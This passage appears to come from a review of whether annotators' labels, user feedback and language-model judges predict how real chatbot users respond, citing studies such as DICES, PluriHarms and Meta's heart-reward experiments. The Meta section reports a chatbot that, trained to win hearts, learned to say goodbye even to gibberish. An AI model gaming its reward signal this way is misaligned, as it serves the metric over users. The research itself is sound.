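A company could avoid both problems by relying on thumbs up and thumbs down ratings from its own users, which come from real users with real requests. But only the few users who choose to click are counted. Petrova and colleagues make a similar criticism of Chatbot Arena, whose voters choose to visit the site.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks can rank models correctly despite a low response rate, as long as the models don't change who responds. Suppose a chatbot satisfies 800 of 1,000 users, and 1% of the satisfied users click thumbs up while 5% of the others click thumbs down. The company receives 8 positive clicks and 10 negative ones, an approval rate of 44%. A worse model that satisfies only 700 users would get 7 positive and 15 negative clicks, or 32%, so the company would still rank the two correctly. But if the worse model is chattier, and this makes its satisfied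 users twice as likely to click, it gets 14 positive and 15 negative clicks, or 48%, and looks like the better model.

### Reweighting the raters

If a developer knows how its raters differ from its users, it can try to correct for the difference. Suppose 80% of raters belong to group A and 20% to group B. Response X is the choice of 60% of A but only 30% of B, so it wins with 54% of the raters' votes:

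0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

If 40% of users belong to group A and 60% to group B, the developer can keep the two preference rates and replace the shares:

0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 30% = 42%

After this correction, X loses. Petrova and colleagues similarly correct for age, ethnicity and politics, but they weight each group by its census share. That predicts what the general population of Britain and the United States would prefer, but a company whose users are mostly under 35 would need different weights.

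Reweighting makes estimates less precise. If 20 of 100 raters are in group B and each counts six times as much as a rater in group A, the usual formula shows that the sample is only as informative as about 50 equally weighted raters. Reweighting also can't make up for a group with no raters at all, like people over 65 in OpenAI's survey.

The correction is valid only if raters and users in the same group judge alike. Suppose group B contains both daily chatbot users, 60% of whom prefer X, and occasional users, 15% of whom do. If a third of B's raters are daily users, B's overall preference for X is 30%, as before. But if two-thirds of B's actual users are daily users, their preference for X is 45%, and the true result is:

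0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 45% = 51%

X wins, as the original figure of 54% indicated. The correction gave the wrong winner because the developer had adjusted for group membership but hadn't measured how often people use chatbots.

HUMAINE suggests that the unmeasured differences between raters and users are large. Prolific sorted judgments by style, for example by whether one model seemed better in every respect or won overall despite seeming less trustworthy. A model's share of wins over the same rival differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles, far more than between demographic groups. Because the styles come from the ratings themselves, the comparison is inflated and a developer can't use the styles to choose raters in advance. But if age, country, education and ethnicity explain only about 1% of the variation in how people judge, adjusting for them will leave most differences between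 raters and users in place.

The same arithmetic applies to prompts, and companies can do it more easily there because their logs show what users ask for. The developer whose test set was half code, for example, could have given the code prompts less weight. This assumes that the test's code prompts resemble users', which is doubtful if the test contains short exercises and users paste in whole files.

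Reweighting cannot correct for some differences between annotators and users. Everyone in a paid sample was willing to judge AI responses for money, which most users have never done. A developer cannot tell from the labels whether that willingness affects which responses people prefer, because everyone in the sample has it.

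## What disagreement among annotators reveals about prediction

Reweighting changes how much each annotator counts, but a developer still has to decide what to do when annotators contradict one another. Suppose six out of ten people judge a chatbot's joke about a politician to be offensive. The developer can't tell from the vote count why the other four disagreed. If they clicked without reading, the developer should ignore their answers. If they read the joke carefully and thought it was fine, many users probably will too, and the four answers are as useful for predicting real use as the other six.

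### Four reasons to disagree

Researchers sort the causes of disagreement in different ways. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces it to the annotator, the data and the context. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) separates noise, such as inattention or unclear guidelines, from signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experiences. Anyone trying to predict what users will do needs to tell four causes apart:

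- **Error.** An annotator misreads a response or clicks the wrong button, and would probably answer differently on a second try.
- **Ambiguous items.** A user asks how to shoot a deer at dawn. One annotator pictures a hunter and another a photographer, and they would agree if they knew which it was.
- **Different readings of the question.** One annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting.
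- **Different values.** Two annotators understand the item and the question in the same way, but disagree about whether a chatbot should joke about religion.

The votes alone may not show which of these causes is behind a disagreement. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes annotators who disagreed about what a sentence implied because they had trouble imagining a different scenario. Usually only one answer was correct, so treating the disagreement as a range of legitimate views would have kept wrong answers in the data.

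### Splits that come back

Dataset builders have usually settled disagreements among annotators by majority vote. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged this in a 2015 article, *Truth Is a Lie*. According to *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026), they argued that disagreement contains information about how difficult a task is, and that a majority vote discards that information.

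Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) studied disagreement among annotators in five datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Their annotators marked on a scale how strongly the second sentence followed, instead of choosing a category. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people inherently disagreed about particular examples, even though the datasets had reported high agreement. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) stresses that these patterns of disagreement were reproducible, and argues that ambiguous content is a central cause. Developers can't learn anything about users from an annotator's misclick, but a reproducible split among annotators may also appear among users.

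High average agreement can hide disagreement about the items that matter most. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of 24,000 tweets that reported 92% agreement. A majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but they did so unanimously for only 1.3%. The average was probably high because most tweets were plainly not hate speech.

### How many people would accept the decision?

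A comment filter has to remove a comment or leave it up, even when people disagree about it. Gordon and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of people would agree with the filter's decision, after correcting for slips in their answers. They define a person's primary label as the answer that person would give most often if they judged the same comment repeatedly without remembering earlier answers.

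Their method starts with annotators who unknowingly judged the same comment twice. If each answer has a probability f of differing from the primary label, two answers to a yes-or-no question will conflict with probability d:

d = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

In a dataset of online comments from Google's Jigsaw unit, annotators contradicted themselves on about 29% of repeats when a comment divided people roughly 60–40. That makes f about 17.6%. If p is the share of annotators who called a comment toxic, the share whose primary label is "toxic" is:

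p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

For a comment that 60% of annotators called toxic, correcting for slips raises the figure to about 65%. The remaining 35% or so had a settled view that the comment was acceptable.

Gordon and colleagues then imagined a classifier that always gives the majority's verdict, which would get a perfect score on a conventional test. The table shows how often individual annotators would agree with it.

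| Task | Agreement with all answers | Agreement after removing estimated slips |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of climate articles | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Objects in photographs | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meanings of ambiguous words | 98.7% | 99.7% |

The credibility figure is the least certain. It comes from 26 people who rated 50 articles. None of them rated the same article twice, so the team had to infer their accidental errors from patterns across annotators.

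When an annotator's primary judgment was that a comment was toxic, this hypothetical classifier would agree only 49% of the time. In the other 51% of cases, most people found the comment acceptable. The team also tested a real model, which scored 0.973 against majority verdicts and 0.726 against individuals' estimated primary labels, on a standard measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

To check their correction, Gordon and colleagues found 2,662 cases in which someone had judged the same comment at least three times, and took that person's most frequent answer as their primary label. The correction closed only 27% of the gap between the original accuracy estimate and the one based on these primary labels. They also acknowledge that annotators may not represent the people a classifier affects, so even a perfect correction would estimate how annotators would react, not users.

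### Safety experts and a large crowd

Aroyo returned to the subject with Taylor and colleagues in *DICES Dataset* (2023). They took 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. They recruited 123 Americans, aiming for a balance of ages and ethnic groups, and had each one judge every conversation. After they removed 19 annotators whose work looked careless, each conversation had 104 judgments, compared with three to five in most annotation projects.

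Annotators answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and company policy. If someone answered yes to any of them, the team counted that person's verdict as unsafe. About 60% of verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Safety specialists at Google also judged each conversation.

The specialists and the crowd's majority disagreed about 34% of the conversations. The specialists called 30% unsafe when the crowd called them safe, and the reverse happened for 4%. Random error is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result, especially with 104 people voting. Under the rule for combining the 16 questions, each annotator also had 16 chances to call a conversation unsafe by mistake, but the crowd was still more lenient.

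The specialists may have read the questions differently, since they write the guidelines that annotators follow. They may also have stricter values. The majority rule may account for part of the gap, because a conversation that 45% of annotators consider unsafe counts as safe. The specialists are probably better judges of whether a response breaks a company's policy, but the crowd's votes are more relevant to how many people would object. Neither set of judgments shows whether a conversation would have hurt anyone.

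Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere disagreement from noise. In their quality check, for example, one reason for removing an annotator was giving every conversation the same label. A careless person might do this, but so might a very permissive person who sincerely considered all 350 conversations safe.

### What more annotators can fix

The limit that unreliable labels set on prediction comes from the formula for attenuation, which shows how much random error weakens a correlation:

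observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of labels × reliability of criterion)

The true correlation is what a researcher would find if neither measurement contained random error. Estimating it requires knowing how reliable the measure of user behavior is, as well as how reliable the annotators' judgments are, because both are noisy. For example, someone who liked a chatbot may not return the next day because they are on a plane.

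Suppose the true correlation between labels and user behavior is 0.5, the behavior has a reliability of 0.8, and one annotator's label has a reliability of 0.31. Averaging labels from k annotators raises their reliability to 0.31k / (1 + 0.31(k − 1)). With nine annotators, the reliability is 0.80, about what Broukhim and colleagues found when roughly nine people scored each spoken response.

| Annotators per response | Reliability of their average | Expected correlation with behavior |
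|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.45 |

Going from one annotator to nine raises the correlation a lot, but no number of annotators can raise it above 0.45. Asking a better question might raise that limit. If another question had a true correlation of 0.8 with user behavior, and its answers were no more reliable, a single annotator would reach 0.40 (0.8 × √(0.31 × 0.8)), the same as nine annotators answering the original question.

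The formula treats all unreliability as random error. When researchers estimate reliability by comparing different people, they also count differences in values as error. Two annotators who disagree about religious jokes lower the measured reliability even if neither would ever change their answer. Researchers have to ask the same people the same questions twice to find out how much of the disagreement is random error.

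### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such repeats in two datasets, PRISM and *PluriHarms*. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 Americans on Prolific rate the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. They deliberately chose many borderline prompts, so people disagree more in this dataset than they would about typical requests.

In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The team judged that 25 of the 44 cases (57%) were "non-attitudes", meaning that the person had no real preference to report. In another 14, people seemed to have constructed their preferences on the spot, such as the person who gave scores of 87 and 54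 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four cases looked like inattention or confusion, and one like a genuine but unsettled opinion.

The 57% figure describes only the 44 cases, not PRISM ratings in general. The team selected those cases because their scores conflicted, and says that they can't show how common non-attitudes are. Sorting them also required subjective judgments about whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. A response's PRISM score may have depended partly on the other responses displayed with it. The same plain greeting could reasonably get 50 beside a warmer one and 100 beside a broken one.

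PluriHarms contains no exact repeats, so the team compared prompts with similar meanings. Scores differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36%). But these came from only seven pairs of prompts, and the team thought the prompts in four of those pairs were different enough to deserve different ratings. In one of the four, the first prompt asked how to win the trust of children under 12 online, and the second asked about teenagers aged 14 to 16.

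The team treated the other three pairs as equivalent, and 16.7% of the ratings of these pairs differed by more than 30 points. The results varied considerably between pairs.

| Subject of the two prompts | Differences over 30 points | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 5.0% | 6.2 and 6.2 |
| Looking for weaknesses in an app | 22.2% | 48.2 and 49.3 |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's controls | 24.2% | 79.6 and 64.7 |

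Many individuals rated the two app prompts differently, but the averages were almost identical because these inconsistencies largely canceled out, as random errors should. For the reactor prompts, the averages differed by 15 points, so collecting more ratings wouldn't remove the effect of wording. However, the reactor prompts may not be perfectly equivalent, since one asks for steps to override the controls while ignoring alarms and the other asks for a plan that suppresses automatic shutdown. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

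### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing highly inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. The effect appears smaller in their appendix. When they drew five annotators at a time, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, so the 18.6% figure probably compares the two halves with each other. Some verdicts would also change if the team split annotators at random, because so many of the prompts are borderline.

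The measure of inconsistency also has a problem. For each theme, such as harm to children, the team compared how much a person's scores varied within the theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. But a theme can include both harmless and dangerous requests. Someone who judges well, giving 5 to a parent's question about car seats and 95 to a request for help with abuse, therefore looks less consistent than someone who gives 90 to everything that mentions children. This could help explain why the more consistent half gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average.

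Removing inconsistent annotators could therefore make predictions worse. It would reduce random error if those annotators were careless, but also make the remaining group stricter. If users judge more like the lenient annotators, predictions based on the remaining labels would overestimate how many users object. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't measure outcomes in deployment, and they leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

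Their practical advice is easier to defend. They suggest that 5–8% of each annotator's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. In their example, adding 500 repeats to 10,000 judgments at 50 cents each costs $250. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, but this is enough to catch only severe problems. If someone contradicts themselves on 20% of repeats in the long run, their measured rate on 20 repeats will fall between 5% and 35% about 95% of the time.

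Repeated items, like other consistency checks, can't show whether annotators read the question differently from one another, because each may apply their own reading consistently. A company can find out only by asking them how they understood it.

### Voting, keeping the split, or modeling individuals

Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer and annotators make independent mistakes. If three people each judge a fact correctly 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time. On questions of taste, majority voting discards the size of the majority, and this can change which model looks better.

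Suppose a developer compares models A and B on 300 prompts that represent real use. On 200 of them, 60% of people prefer A, and on the other 100, 10% do. A wins the majority vote on two-thirds of the prompts, but people would choose it in only 43% of comparisons (2/3 × 60% + 1/3 × 10%). A developer who counts majority votes would therefore pick the model that people choose less often, even though every majority label is correct.

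Keeping the whole distribution of answers avoids training a model to be certain when annotators disagree. If 60% preferred A, the developer records that and trains the model to predict 60%. Discarding prompts on which people are widely split, as NVIDIA's team did for HelpSteer3, loses information about requests that users will still make.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to classify 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4, and it classified about 70% as allowing more than one good answer. The team then collected 25 judgments for each of a set of responses. Reward models and language models acting as judges matched human ratings less well when annotators' preferences diverged, even if the responses were of similar overall quality.

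The distribution of annotators' judgments doesn't by itself settle what to do. As Gordon and colleagues point out, a model could predict perfectly that 55% of people consider a video unacceptable, but YouTube would still have to decide whether the video can earn advertising money. Raw distributions also include accidental errors, which can make people look more divided than they are.

A developer can also model particular groups or individuals. *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates separate labels for groups of annotators and filters out people who seem to answer carelessly. This helps when groups differ systematically. But in PluriHarms, demographic and psychological traits explained only about 2% of the variation in harm ratings, or 7% when Li and colleagues allowed traits to interact. As in HUMAINE, a person's background was a weak predictor of their judgments.

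An annotator's own past ratings predict their other ratings better than the group's average ratings do. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict each annotator's ratings of 50 prompts from ratings of 100 others. Given the group's average ratings, the model was off by an average of 25 points out of 100, barely better than its 26-point error with no ratings. Given the annotator's own ratings, it was off by 20 points.

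The best method depends on why people disagree:

| Source of disagreement | What to do about it | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Include repeats and allow more time | Average or majority vote |
| Ambiguous item | Add the missing context | Keep the distribution if the context isn't available |
| Different readings of the question | Rewrite the question or split it up | Fix the question first |
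| Different values | Collect answers from the people the product is for | Keep the distribution for a shared product, or model individuals if it can adapt |

None of these comparisons tested whether a method predicts users better. Gordon and colleagues checked their correction against annotators' own repeated answers, Jiang and colleagues compared models with annotators' ratings, and Li and colleagues predicted more ratings by the same 100 people. PRISM-X came closer because its participants compared newly trained models. Personalization added little in that test.

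The difference between PluriHarms and PRISM-X may come from what each study asked people to do. Some people rarely give a score above 60, and a model that learns this will predict their ratings much more accurately. But the habit lowers their scores for both responses in a pair, so learning it doesn't help predict which one they will choose.

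## Do offline judgments predict what users choose and do?

Testing whether annotators' judgments predict real use requires scores from before launch and a record of what users then did with the same systems. Search-engine researchers have made this comparison since at least 2000. Chatbot companies have begun to publish similar studies, but the scores they test mostly come from language models acting as judges or from models trained on users' own behavior. Even if models trained on users' past behavior can predict what users do next, hired annotators may not be able to.

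### Relevant documents and successful searches

Researchers compare two search engines offline by running both on a fixed set of queries. Assessors have already judged which documents are relevant to each query, so a program can score the two rankings. One common score is average precision. At each relevant document, the program calculates the share of results so far that are relevant, then averages those shares. Suppose three documents are relevant to a query. An engine that ranks them first, second and fourth scores (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92. An engine that ranks them first, fourth and eighth scores (1/1 + 2/4 + 3/8) / 3 = 0.63.

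In *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000) tested whether gains in offline tests help people. They chose the ranking method that improved most on a baseline offline, then gave both systems to 24 people with six search tasks. Each task was to find as many different examples of something as possible. The offline score, averaged over queries, was 0.32 for the improved system and 0.27 for the baseline, but people did not save significantly more relevant documents with the improved system. Turpin and Hersh (2001) investigated the mismatch in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*.

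People can make up for a weaker ranking. In the example above, someone who reads ten results will find the same three documents with either engine, and they only have to read a little more with the second. The experiment was also small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

Ten years later, *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?* (Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues, 2010) found that offline scores based on assessors' judgments did predict which rankings people preferred. People preferred rankings from the systems that scored better, both in ordinary web search and in search designed to return varied results.

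The two findings are compatible because a person can see that one list is better and still complete the task with the other. The same could happen with chatbots, since a user who gets a poor response can rephrase the question. Annotators might then correctly predict which response users prefer, even if the choice of response has little effect on whether users finish their task.

The scoring formula also affects how well a score predicts which results users prefer, even when the assessors' judgments stay the same. Sirotkin (2011), in *Predicting User Preferences*, found that counting more results per query can make the prediction worse. A likely reason is that users seldom look far down the list, so they never notice differences among the extra results.

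### Predicting hearts

Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, which Meta calls a love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which responses would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of responses get one, so the team built a training set of a million responses, 10% of which had hearts.

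The team chose hearts partly because they were linked to people staying. New users who gave hearts to a share of responses ten percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher. These are only correlations, and people who already like chatbots may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

Han and colleagues tested the reward model on ten past versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to attract hearts. They used it to score each version's responses to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the version's average score with the change in hearts it had produced in an A/B test. The correlation was 0.95. This prediction used some users' hearts to forecast other users' hearts and involved no hired annotators.

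With only ten versions, the correlation is uncertain. Even if the versions were independent of one another, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.80 to 0.99. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the reward model can reliably order versions that differ only slightly. If scores and outcomes follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.95 means that the reward model would correctly order two randomly chosen versions about 90% of the time, but only about 67% of the time if their true effects differed by a fifth of a standard deviation.

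Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight training gave to the reward model's predicted hearts. Training for all three also used helpfulness and safety scores from reward models built on expert annotators' comparisons. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No weight | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
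| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model correctly predicted the direction of the changes, but the gains are small in absolute terms. A 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million responses instead of 1,000. Given the margin of error, the 9.7% increase could be as small as about 1% or as large as about 19%.

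The models' responses became more cheerful and included about half as many follow-up questions. The models also learned to say goodbye. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so responses containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. When a user typed gibberish, the high-weight model repeatedly said goodbye. The reward model still predicted hearts in this case, but a heart had become a weaker sign of a good response.

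This experiment also allows a rare comparison between annotators and users. The helpfulness score, which came from annotators' labels, ranked the three models in the opposite order from users' hearts. The high-weight model scored 0.25 points lower than the original model. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this means annotators would choose the original model's response over the high-weight model's about 56% of the time. Han and colleagues describe the drops in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but these percentages mean little because a Bradley–Terry score has no natural zero.

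A company would therefore have kept the original model if it went by annotators' labels, but released the high-weight one if it went by hearts. Annotators were asked to judge helpfulness, while users mostly gave hearts for a warm tone, so the disagreement doesn't make the annotators wrong. Han and colleagues thought the moderate version struck the better balance. They don't report how well the helpfulness score tracked hearts across the ten earlier versions, which would have been a more direct test of annotators' labels.

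### Predicting return visits

A second team at Meta, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026), wanted to choose which candidate models to include in the company's limited schedule of A/B tests. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, they trained a classifier on records of real conversations to predict whether a user would start another session within six hours. To evaluate a candidate, they had it respond to 4,832 saved conversations, averaged the classifier's scores and subtracted the average for the model it would face in the A/B test. They wanted this difference to predict how the candidate would change engagement over seven days of the test.

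Three things have to line up for this to work, which Li and colleagues call alignments:

- **The label and the outcome.** Coming back within six hours has to say something about engagement over a week. It would not if most people who return in the evening then disappear.
- **The classifier and the new model.** The classifier learned from responses by existing models, and it has to judge correctly a candidate that may write quite differently.
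- **The saved conversations and the experiment.** If the candidate's advantage is in planning long trips, a set of recipe questions will not reveal it.

Later steps can't correct a failure at an earlier one. For example, if six-hour returns are unrelated to weekly engagement, choosing conversations better won't help. Li and colleagues tested the chain's final predictions but did not validate the first two steps separately.

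The classifier's raw score is not a forecast of engagement, so the team added a calibration step. It predicts the change in engagement as a weighted sum of four numbers known before launch:

predicted change = d × (β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄)

One of the four is the difference in classifier scores. Another is whether the candidate's capability tier is higher than, lower than or equal to that of the model it is tested against. The factor d adjusts for the length of the A/B test. The team estimated the weights β from earlier experiments and then froze them, so the results of later experiments could not influence the predictions.

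The team also needed a rule for deciding when a prediction was right. Each prediction has an interval showing how much it would vary with a different sample of saved conversations. If the whole interval is above zero, the system calls a rise in engagement, and if the whole interval is below zero, it calls a fall. If the interval includes zero, the system abstains. The A/B test has its own interval. A call that engagement will rise is correct if the A/B interval is entirely above zero and in the wrong direction if that interval is entirely below zero. If the A/B interval includes zero, the experiment has not confirmed the call.

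Precision is the share of calls that were correct, and recall is the share of clear A/B results that the system called correctly. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × correct calls / (all calls + clear A/B results)

In the last batch of 113 comparisons, the calibrated score gave 75 predictions and the A/B tests gave 68 clear results. The tests confirmed 58 of the 75 predictions, so precision was 77%, recall was 85%, and F1 was 81.1%. The table covers all 489 comparisons, from 27 experiments.

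| Comparisons | Number | Raw score: F1 and wrong-direction calls | Calibrated score: F1 and wrong-direction calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiments, some used to build the system | 286 | 75.8%, 8 | 82.9%, 2 |
| First batch after the freeze | 90 | 0%, 22 | 77.2%, 0 |
| Second batch after the freeze | 113 | 34.3%, 31 | 81.1%, 0 |
| – of which different capability tiers | 35 | 3.0%, 31 | 97.1%, 0 |
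| – of which the same tier | 78 | 63.0%, 0 | 66.7%, 0 |

The raw score did not hold up as the calibrated score did. In the earlier experiments, 57 of its 64 calls between models of different tiers were correct. In the next batch, all 22 such calls were in the wrong direction, so a team that trusted the raw score because of its overall record would have chosen the wrong model each time. The new candidates had much higher raw scores than most earlier ones, and the few earlier candidates with similar scores had mostly done worse than their scores predicted too.

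Calibration fixed this mainly by using the capability tier. In the first batch after the freeze, the tier label alone gave the right direction for all 22 comparisons, and the classifier added nothing. The classifier did help in an earlier group of 84 comparisons, where F1 was 48% with the tier alone, 64% with the classifier alone, and 78% with both.

The results are much weaker for models in the same tier. The calibrated score's 3.7-point lead over the raw score in the second batch could be due to chance. Across both later batches, the A/B tests confirmed 25 of the 54 same-tier calls based on the calibrated score. None of the 54 was in the wrong direction, and some of the unconfirmed calls may be right about effects too small for the A/B test to detect. But Li and colleagues say that Meta uses the system to choose among training checkpoints and system prompts, which mostly means comparing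 models in the same tier.

The absence of wrong-direction calls is also less conclusive than it looks. Many comparisons share a control model or a population of users, so it is better to count experiments than comparisons. The calibrated score made calls in 12 of the 13 later experiments and got no direction wrong. That record is still compatible with a wrong-direction call in as many as 22% of future experiments. The researchers also chose their analysis, including the split by tier, after they knew the results, although every prediction predated its experiment.

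Li and colleagues tested their system against five other offline evaluators that Meta was using, on 157 comparisons from seven experiments. Their calibrated score reached an F1 of 72%, and the best of the other five reached 47%. They describe the five as a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checkers and never mention human labels. In this test, a score built on users' behavior predicted users' behavior better than several automated evaluators did, but the results don't show how a panel of hired annotators would have done.

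The choice of conversations also affected accuracy. A language model picked moments when a strong and a weak assistant would probably respond differently, such as when a user's request was ambiguous. With 100 conversations selected this way, F1 was 66%, compared with 32% for 100 random ones, though the advantage shrank as the sets grew. The team also had a simulated user continue each conversation. For the same number of classifier scores, 250 conversations continued for three turns gave an F1 of 80%, compared with 68% for 1,000 single responses. This fits earlier evidence that a single turn can leave out what shapes a user's overall impression. But the team chose these settings using the same data it used to measure them. On a larger set of experiments, the gain from continuing conversations was about 7 points and could have been zero.

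The system predicts return visits, which don't always mean that the user benefited. Li and colleagues point out that a user may also come back because the first response didn't help.

### When a language model does the judging

Many developers use a language model as the judge because it is cheap and can score every response. In *From Metrics to Meaning*, Zhao, Patterson and colleagues at Amazon tested whether such scores could substitute for users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a company chatbot. A model scored responses on six qualities, including whether they covered the whole question and stuck to their sources. The team learned how these scores related to past user ratings, then estimated how an update to the chatbot had changed satisfaction.

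For one category of questions that the update was meant to improve, satisfaction fell on both measures, by 0.36 in the users' ratings and by 0.03 in the model's scores. Across all questions, the users' ratings rose by 0.16, while the estimate from the model's scores fell by 0.06.

Zhao and colleagues treat the agreement as evidence that their method works and the disagreement as evidence that users' ratings are biased. By that reasoning, no result could count against the method, although the ratings may well be biased, since users rated only about 3% of responses. The study also compared February with March instead of assigning users at random. The number of questions rose from 1,413 to 6,616 between the two months, so the users or their questions may have changed along with the chatbot.

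Zhang and colleagues ran a larger test using public votes on answers from Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. For each of several hundred questions, they took four answers, ranging from the least to the most popular, and asked four language models to rank them. A correlation of 1 between a model's ranking and the users' ranking would mean that the orders were identical, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Method | Average correlation with users' order | Found the most popular answer |
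|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0 | 25% |
| ChatGPT | −0.13 | 14% |
| DeepSeek | −0.08 | 14% |
| Llama | 0.00 | 8% |
| Claude | 0.18 | 16% |
| Predictor trained on votes | 0.36 | 44% |

All four judges picked the most popular answer less often than chance, possibly because they often gave several answers the same score. The predictor in the last row was trained on real votes to predict popularity from ratings of each answer's logic, emotion and expression. It did much better than the judges, so the text contains information about popularity that they did not use. Its correlation of 0.36 is still modest, as expected when votes also depend on who wrote an answer and how early it appeared.

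The models seem to misjudge what attracts votes. When Zhang and colleagues asked them to write answers aimed at higher levels of engagement, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. On the real sites, popular answers were more emotional and more vivid, and answers with explicit reasoning tended to get slightly fewer votes. These are correlations, so adding emotion to an answer wouldn't necessarily win it votes. A judge that rewards careful explanation may still be right about which answer is better informed.

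In the same study, 100 hired annotators compared AI-written answers with real ones to the same questions and said which they would rather like or endorse. They chose the AI answer in 60% of 134 pairs, although they thought it looked more human-written in only 7%. Nobody posted the AI answers on the sites, so whether they would have won more votes is unknown. The annotators also didn't rank the real answers, so the study doesn't show whether they predict votes better than the language models do.

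### Complaints and praise inside conversations

Few users click a feedback button, but many comment on a chatbot's response in their replies. For example, someone who asked for a chart may write back, "Could you label the y-axis?" Developers would like to use such messages in place of annotators' labels because they come from people doing their own tasks. Researchers disagree about how useful the messages are.

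Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, studied two public collections of conversations and found that, after the first few turns, more than half of users' messages contained this feedback. Most of it was negative, and the praise was less trustworthy. Prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users congratulated the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Simply training a model to earn praise would also reward it for complying with such requests.

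Complaints are more specific, so Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn from their content. They took prompts whose original answers had drawn complaints and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each, one from the prompt alone and one that took the complaint into account. They then trained small models on each kind of answer. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, the models trained on answers that used the complaints did better in three of four comparisons. On WildBench, which has longer and harder questions from real users, they did worse in all four.

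Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) think the fault lies in how researchers grade the answers. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they had models revise faulty responses with and without the user's complaint. In real conversations, the larger of two models fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it, while the smaller model fixed it in 53% and 26%. When only the revision that used the complaint fixed the problem, a language model acting as judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one.

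The results from real conversations are uncertain because human checks barely agreed with the automated measure of whether a problem was fixed (a kappa of 0.24). The measure also favors the revision that used the complaint, since it is based on whether the answer addressed that complaint. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran a cleaner test by planting errors in good responses, for example by reversing cause and effect, and here human checks agreed well with the measure (0.81). The judge still preferred the corrected answer only 55% of the time for the larger model, compared with 81% for the smaller one.

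These results help explain why Liu and colleagues found so little benefit. In one of their tests, a reward model scored answers written with and without the user's complaint. The answer that used the complaint scored higher 48% of the time when the model was given the complaint, but only 19% of the time when it was given just the original request. Without the complaint, a judge can easily mistake the improvement for a flaw, and the same is true of hired annotators who see only the prompt.

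The two teams also kept different feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues discarded about half of the complaints because they applied to only one person. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and later mention being vegan. Discarding such a remark makes sense when training a model for everyone, but it may be the most useful part of the conversation for predicting whether that user will be satisfied.

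In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) turned such messages into training data on a larger scale. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction in about 13% of 148,715 conversations. It then summarized what each user seemed to want and wrote a response to match. The resulting dataset has 20,281 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

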